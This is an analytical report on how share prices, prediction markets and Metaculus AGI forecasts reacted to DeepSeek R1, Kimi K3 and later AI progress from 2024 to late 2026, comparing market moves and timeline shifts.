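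The opposite argument is that cheaper AI leads people to use more of it. If a new method needed only a tenth as much chip time per answer, demand for chips would halve if people asked for five times as many answers, but double if they asked for twenty times as many. The two sides therefore disagree about whether use will grow enough to outweigh the saving.

Taboga finds that people used far more Chinese and open-weight models in the eighteen months after R1, but they also used more closed ones, and demand for AI chips did not decline. That counts against any prediction that demand would collapse. It doesn't show that R1 increased demand, because companies might have bought just as many chips without it. Reasoning models also use far more computation per answer than ordinary ones, so some of the growth would have come from o1 and its successors anyway.

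*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) compared the share prices of American companies that had been more and less exposed to generative AI before R1. The more exposed companies gained 1.2% relative to the less exposed ones, after allowing for general market movements. The effect was larger for companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which have the most to gain from a free model they can run themselves. Investors therefore seem to have thought R1 was good for companies that use AI but bad for companies that sell chips.

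In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index. It was about as close to the best American models as R1 had been, but it was not especially cheap. According to Taboga, running the whole index on Kimi K3 cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas R1's prices had been less than a tenth of o1's. If investors had sold Nvidia shares in 2025 because China was catching up, the shares should have fallen about as much after Kimi K3's release.

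| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese) | No data | −17.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount around both releases, but Nvidia fell much less in 2026, when the heaviest losers were Chinese companies that compete directly with Moonshot. This fits Taboga's explanation that R1 was news about the cost of producing AI, while Kimi K3 was news of another supplier at the usual price. The 2026 window also included an escalation in the war between the US and Iran and a wider fall in chip shares, which complicates the comparison. Taboga treats the figures as descriptive,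 not as estimates of the models' effects.

The third explanation is that other news caused part of Nvidia's fall. The pattern of losses can't rule out a tariff on foreign-made chips, for example, because that would also hurt chip companies more than the rest of the market. However, Taboga lists only one complication for January 2025, which is earnings season. Fear of tariffs may have added to the selling, but it doesn't explain why Amazon and Meta, which depend on imported chips, held steady or rose.

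Bond yields also show little sign that a model's nationality mattered. Björkegren finds that long-term US yields typically rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of open-weight models and fell by about as much around closed ones. Among open models, the rise did not differ meaningfully between Chinese and other developers. These results are averages over many releases, so they are weak evidence about R1 alone.

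### How could shares crash while DeepSeek's odds stayed low?

Three days after Nvidia's shares fell, Polymarket traders gave DeepSeek about a 5% chance of topping the Arena at the end of February. Those odds are consistent with the fall in Nvidia's shares. The Polymarket contract depended on a single ranking at noon on one day, while Nvidia's share price depends on how much money Nvidia will make over many years, regardless of which company has the best model.

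Suppose Nvidia would be worth half as much if AI needed far fewer chips, and R1 led investors to raise their estimate of the chance of that from 10% to 40%. Nvidia's shares would then fall from 95% to 80% of what they would be worth without that risk, a drop of about 16%. A trader could agree with those estimates and still think DeepSeek had almost no chance of passing Google and OpenAI within a month.

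Conversely, if DeepSeek had taken first place with a model that needed ten times as many chips, its contract would have paid a dollar and Nvidia's share price might have risen.

Far more money was at stake in the share market, so Nvidia's fall is hard to dismiss as the work of a few careless traders. But a share price is much harder to translate into a forecast. A fall of 17% could mean that investors were certain of slightly lower profits, or that they saw a small chance of a disaster. The leaderboard contract gave a clear probability, but the outcome it covered mattered much less.

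### How far behind are Chinese models in 2026?

The American lead on the Arena has shrunk. In May 2023 the best American model was more than 300 points ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Fortune (2026). The gap was 103 points in January 2024 and 23 in February 2025, according to the Stanford figures in Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*. With a 23-point lead, the American model should win only about 53% of votes against the Chinese one. Stanford's 2026 report describes the gap as effectively closed, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*.

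Other tests suggest a longer American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems. Kimi K3 seemed to cut that lead sharply in July, when only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the Artificial Analysis index. American companies soon responded with new releases, as Taboga notes, so Chinese models are still months behind.

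For many customers, a gap of that size doesn't matter. Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its rankings probably overstate Chinese models' share of all AI use. Serving a large market also takes computing capacity as well as a good model. Moonshot didn't have enough when Kimi K3 came out and had to stop taking new subscribers for a while.

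Bettors still doubted in 2026 that a Chinese model would take first place. Kalshi's market on whether one would do so before 2027 stood at 12% on 8 June, according to Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*. A similar Polymarket contract was at about 8% in mid-May and had gone a full day without a trade, according to Orrery's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*.

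Kalshi's market resolves Yes only if a Chinese model holds the top rank alone, or shares it only with other Chinese models, in the ranking with style control turned off. R1's joint first place with style control on in January 2025 would have failed both conditions. Kimi K3 came out after the June price, but no Chinese company had won any of Polymarket's monthly contracts by the end of October. If traders' view of China's chances had otherwise stayed the same, the approaching deadline would have lowered Kalshi's price from 12% to about 2% by early December.

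## Did forecasts of when AGI will arrive move, and did the change last?

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive moved roughly two years earlier in the winter of 2024–25, but the change didn't last the year. Metaculus's main AGI question had a median of April 2030 in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. By January 2026 the median was November 2033. It moved earlier again in the second half of 2026 and was back at April 2030 in early December.

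### What would count as AGI?

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI, both from 2020. The weak question is about the first single system that can do all of these things:

- pass a Turing test in text, of the kind once used for a chatbot competition called the Loebner Prize
- get 90% on a set of sentences with pronouns that only common sense can resolve
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data
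- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

According to The Decoder, both questions require a unified system that can explain its actions. A chatbot combined with a separate game-playing program therefore wouldn't qualify.

Reasoning models are good at exam mathematics, but ordinary chatbots had already reached or nearly reached the exam thresholds. Practice on mathematics problems does little to teach a model to play a video game. In March 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* market put the chance at 29%. One had bet 500 mana on NO because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* and unified-system requirements.

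The strong question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has criteria that are harder to meet. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists them. They include a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which human judges try to unmask the machine with difficult questions. The system must average 90% on a broad test of academic knowledge, solve programming problems at the first attempt, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

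DeepSeek reported that R1 averaged 90.8% on the knowledge test, so reasoning models had probably met that requirement. The programming requirement was also within reach. But neither o3 nor R1 could control a robot, and their scores were only indirect evidence about when a robot would build the car.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, calls this definition too strict because an AI could do most remote office work and still fail the robotics criterion. It also calls the definition too lax, because an AI could meet every criterion and still be unable to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea.

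### Two years of the strong question

| Date | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Years ahead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 7.0 | Metaculus |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5.1 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 7.6 | Metaculus |
| Late January 2026 | November 2033 | | 7.8 | Wiblin |
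| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | | 7.1 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | 6.7 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 4.0 | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | | 3.4 | Metaculus |

The January 2026 figure comes from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, 2026). The 26 February figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. That copy is most likely from October, but it could be from late July.

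Published accounts of this history disagree, mainly because the median forecast moved so quickly around the start of 2025. Wiblin starts from a median date of July 2031 and describes a delay of about two and a half years. July 2031 is plausible for January, but the median date was half a year later than that just before Christmas and more than a year earlier by late February. Measured from the February low, the delay was over three and a half years.

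An 80,000 Hours article gives an even chance of AGI by 2031 as of December 2024, which fits the copy from 22 December. But a chart caption in the same article gives the "mean estimate" as five years away. Metaculus displays a median, which was seven years away in December and about five in February.

All these movements are small compared with an earlier one. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year.

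### Was it o3 or R1?

Ryan Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), posted between the o3 announcement and R1's release, gives the best reading from that period. Kidd thought the strong forecast had moved about a year earlier, to mid-2031, with the launch of o3. But it had fluctuated between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so a one-year shift was within its usual range. A Manifold market on the date of AGI had also moved a year earlier, from 2030 to 2029.

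Kidd suggested that forecasters may already have allowed for models that think for longer. They may also have been slow to react. If the median forecast was about mid-2032 before o3, as Kidd's account implies, only about half of the one-year drop happened within two days of the announcement.

The median forecast moved even earlier after R1. In early February it was around the middle of 2030, and by 22 February it was 4 April 2030, at least a year earlier than before R1's release. This shift was at least as large as the one after o3, but R1 is only one of several possible causes. OpenAI announced Stargate, its huge data-centre project, on 21 January and released o3-mini ten days later. Some forecasters were probably still updating on o3.

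Enthusiastic new forecasters could also have produced much of the change by themselves. The number of forecasters rose by 62, from 1,437 to 1,499, between the December and February copies, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight.

The weak question's median moved from 11 December 2026, on the day after o3's announcement, to October 2026 by 30 December. It was still October 2026 on 2 March, six weeks after R1's release. If R1 had convinced forecasters that AI was advancing faster in general, the weak date should have moved too. At most, the dates suggest that o3 brought both forecasts forward a little, and that something in the following weeks, possibly R1, brought only the strong one forward again.

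### Would OpenAI announce AGI?

Some markets were about whether OpenAI would announce that it had built AGI. In early February 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance of an announcement that year at 27%, and Kalshi traders put it at 24%. Manifold traders gave a 14% chance that AGI would actually arrive in 2025.

OpenAI could announce AGI without having achieved it, for example as marketing. It also had a non-technical reason to make or withhold an announcement, because its agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology it had to share.

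Manifold's market *Will OpenAI hint at … or claim to have AGI* covered both outright claims and official actions that implied such a claim. After OpenAI announced o3, traders bought 5,000 and 1,000 mana of YES, and one argued that beating people on a test named after AGI might count as a hint. Another offered to bet 5,000 mana on NO at 50%. The order of the comments suggests that the price was back at about 22% before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in early January that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". The price then reached at least 32%, but was 22% again by 22 February.

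Traders also drew opposite conclusions from the news. One thought competition from DeepSeek would push OpenAI to reach AGI by about May. Another bet on NO because the Stargate project would take years, which seemed to imply a slow timeline.

Metaculus forecasters were far more sceptical. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed* (2024) opened on the day of the o3 announcement, and an undated copy shows a forecast of 5% from 355 forecasters. The question covered every major lab, so its probability should have been higher than for a question about OpenAI alone, unless its criteria were much stricter. By 30 October the forecast was 1%.

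OpenAI did not announce AGI in 2025, so a trader who bought NO on Polymarket for 73 cents in early February earned 37% by the end of the year. Interest on the money tied up could explain only a few cents of the 27-cent YES price.

Manifold's forecasts of AGI itself were also earlier than Metaculus's. In early February, traders gave a 47% chance that it would arrive before 2028 and 57% before 2029. To count, a system had to be able to perform any intellectual task, but it did not have to control a robot. A Manifold market that copied the strong question's criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had 23 traders and an average date of 2036. An average is usually later than a median on such questions because a few very late dates raise it, but the criteria mattered too.

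### Why did the dates move later in 2025?

Wiblin attributes the longer timelines mostly to disappointment with reasoning models. Many people in the industry had hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would also make models better at messier work that can't be checked automatically. There was a precedent, since training chatbots to follow instructions had improved them at almost everything people asked for. The new models became much better at mathematics, logic and programming, but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had removed one plausible route to very fast progress.

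The second reason was that thinking time takes a lot of computing power and money. Wiblin cites evidence that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer. Going from no thinking time to a minute per question was feasible, but the world didn't have enough chips to increase that to ten or a hundred minutes. If so, much of the gain could happen only once. In some cases an AI agent already cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human programmer.

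Companies could instead do more reinforcement learning, but it is inefficient. A model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning that are graded only on whether the final answer is right, without identifying which step went wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Wiblin uses, thought it might be a millionth as efficient as pre-training per unit of computation.

Older doubts also resurfaced. AI models didn't learn on the job as a new employee does, and they changed most workplaces much less than their test scores suggested they would. *AI 2027* had also left out of its first forecasting model how much harder it gets to find further improvements. Including this made its forecast dates one to two years later.

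Wiblin wasn't confident in this explanation even in January. AI companies had found something new to scale up whenever one method reached its limits, and they might do so again.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the ARC puzzles, recalled that at the start of the year he had put the chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 at 25%. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, he lowered this to about 15%. His chance for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%.

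Greenblatt relied mainly on tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt had thought even faster progress was plausible, with models reaching eight-hour tasks by then. He also noted that o3 might have caused a one-time jump, after which progress returned to something closer to its earlier pace.

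If the chance of AGI arriving were the same every month, time alone would have lowered Greenblatt's two forecasts to about 22% and 47%. So he had become more doubtful about AGI in the next few years, but his opinion about 2033 had barely changed.

People often blame GPT-5 for the wider change of mood, too. Wiblin later described it as exactly on trend technically but "a massive flop" in the public imagination. The weak question gives a way to check its effect, because copies survive from shortly before and after the release on 7 August:

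| Date | Median for weak AGI | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 23.7 |
| 2 March 2025 | October 2026 | About 19.5 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21.5 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 19.6 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 23.6 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24.1 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10.3 |

Metaculus's median forecast on this question barely changed around GPT-5's release, going from 2 May 2027 three weeks before it to 19 April 2027 three weeks after. The median had already moved later by seven months between March and July, and it moved later by another six months between the end of August and the end of October. GPT-5 may have contributed to the autumn shift.

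The table also shows that a later forecast date doesn't always mean a longer expected wait. Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median date for weak AGI moved 18 months later, but 18 months had passed, so it was still about two years away. On the strong question, the expected wait grew from 5.1 years in February 2025 to 7.8 years in January 2026, so the passing of time can't fully explain the later date.

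### Did the reasons for pessimism hold up?

By July 2026, Wiblin thought the January episode might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. While he was finishing his research, programmers began reporting that AI agents could complete whole projects, and many credited Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The programmer Andrej Karpathy had called agents "slop" in October and thought they needed another decade of work. Two months later, he described the new ones as a powerful alien tool.

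Wiblin withdrew much of the argument about cost. He had reasoned that AI would become uneconomical because models needed more and more computation to complete the longer tasks in METR's tests. But those tasks also take a person longer. An analysis by Redwood Research found that AI cost about 3% as much as a human for the tasks it completed, and that this share hadn't risen as the tasks got longer. At that rate, a company could run a model about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. Wiblin cautioned that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

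He stood by his argument about weak transfer. He thought agents had improved because companies trained them specifically for programming and similar work, and that nobody outside the companies knew how much this helped with other tasks. Experiments in which agents ran whole businesses supported his view. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had put one in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it sometimes forgot to order food, and it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

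After weighing all this, Wiblin brought his forecast forward by about a year. In January he would have been shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027. By July he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible.

### When did the dates move earlier again?

Metaculus forecasters responded slowly to the new agents. The median on the strong question moved from November 2033 in January to September 2032 in mid-March, but by 20 June, half a year after programmers had changed their minds, it had moved back to February 2033. The large change came between the June and October copies, when the median moved 27 months earlier on the strong question and nearly 10 months earlier on the weak one.

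AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, had begun to shorten its forecasts sooner. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that timelines shortened only slightly further in August. By then the group preferred a new method, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and extrapolates the extra speed. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.2 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.2, so one doubling gives 1.4 times and the next gives 1.8. With this method, the group doesn't have to decide how long a task an AI must complete before it can replace a programmer.

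The sharp change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

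Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, AI Futures Project had found that measured progress was only about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure later revised to 75%.

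METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Applying the same 80% to both ends gives an AI contribution of roughly 1.2 to 2.5 times. This uncertainty matters because, at the low end, the research loop that the forecast relies on has hardly started.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also changed its date for superhuman AI that month, from 2031 to about 2028. Most of the change on Metaculus came before either announcement, if the October copy is correctly dated. The strong median there fell by only another seven months between October and early December.

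Metaculus's dates are still later than these groups', and robotics is probably a large part of the reason. In the October copy, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI. Counting from the median date for weak AGI, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for strong AGI. Medians from different questions don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question. But this order makes sense if many forecasters expect AI to surpass human thinking before a robot can build the model Ferrari.

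### Which movement was the mistake?

The strong medians of February 2025 and December 2026 are only 11 days apart, but that doesn't show that forecasters were right after R1 and wrong to move to later dates afterwards. The February forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI before 10 October 2026, and that date has passed. Someone who held that forecast and learned only that AGI hadn't arrived would have had to keep moving the median later.

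It is possible to estimate how much later by fitting a smooth curve to the February forecast and removing the dates that have gone by:

| | February 2025 forecast, adjusted only for time | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Mid-2031 | June 2033 |
| Late January 2026 | Late 2031 | November 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | Mid-2032 | February 2033 |
| Early December 2026 | First half of 2033 | April 2030 |

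The left-hand dates are approximate, because three points on a forecast don't fully determine its shape. Even so, nearly half of the forecast's shift to later dates up to January 2026 could be due to time passing without AGI arriving. The rest, about two years, came from forecasters becoming more pessimistic. Forecasters now expect AGI about three years earlier than the February forecast would imply today.

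That extra pessimism of late 2025 now looks like the clearest mistake. One of its main arguments was based on comparing the cost of AI on long tasks with its cost on short ones, but the relevant comparison was with the cost of a person doing the same task. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, which supports this view. Todd suggests that reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

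The earliest dates forecast in the winter of 2024–25 have also done badly. In March 2025 the median forecast for the weak question was about October 2026, and the question was still open when that month came. One miss proves little, because even when forecasts are good, about half of events should come later than the median date. It's also unclear how much of the delay is due to limits in what AI can do. By September 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, but the weak question still required a single system that could learn *Montezuma's Revenge* and had been trained on hardly any SAT papers. AI companies have little commercial reason to meet either condition.

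Judging last year's forecasts by today's only compares one opinion with another, and the pessimists could still be right on the strong question. AI might automate its own research in 2027, as AI Futures Project expects, while robots remain unable to assemble the car until 2033. November 2033 would then be a better forecast than April 2030, even though the people who forecast 2033 had been wrong about how fast AI would improve at almost everything else.
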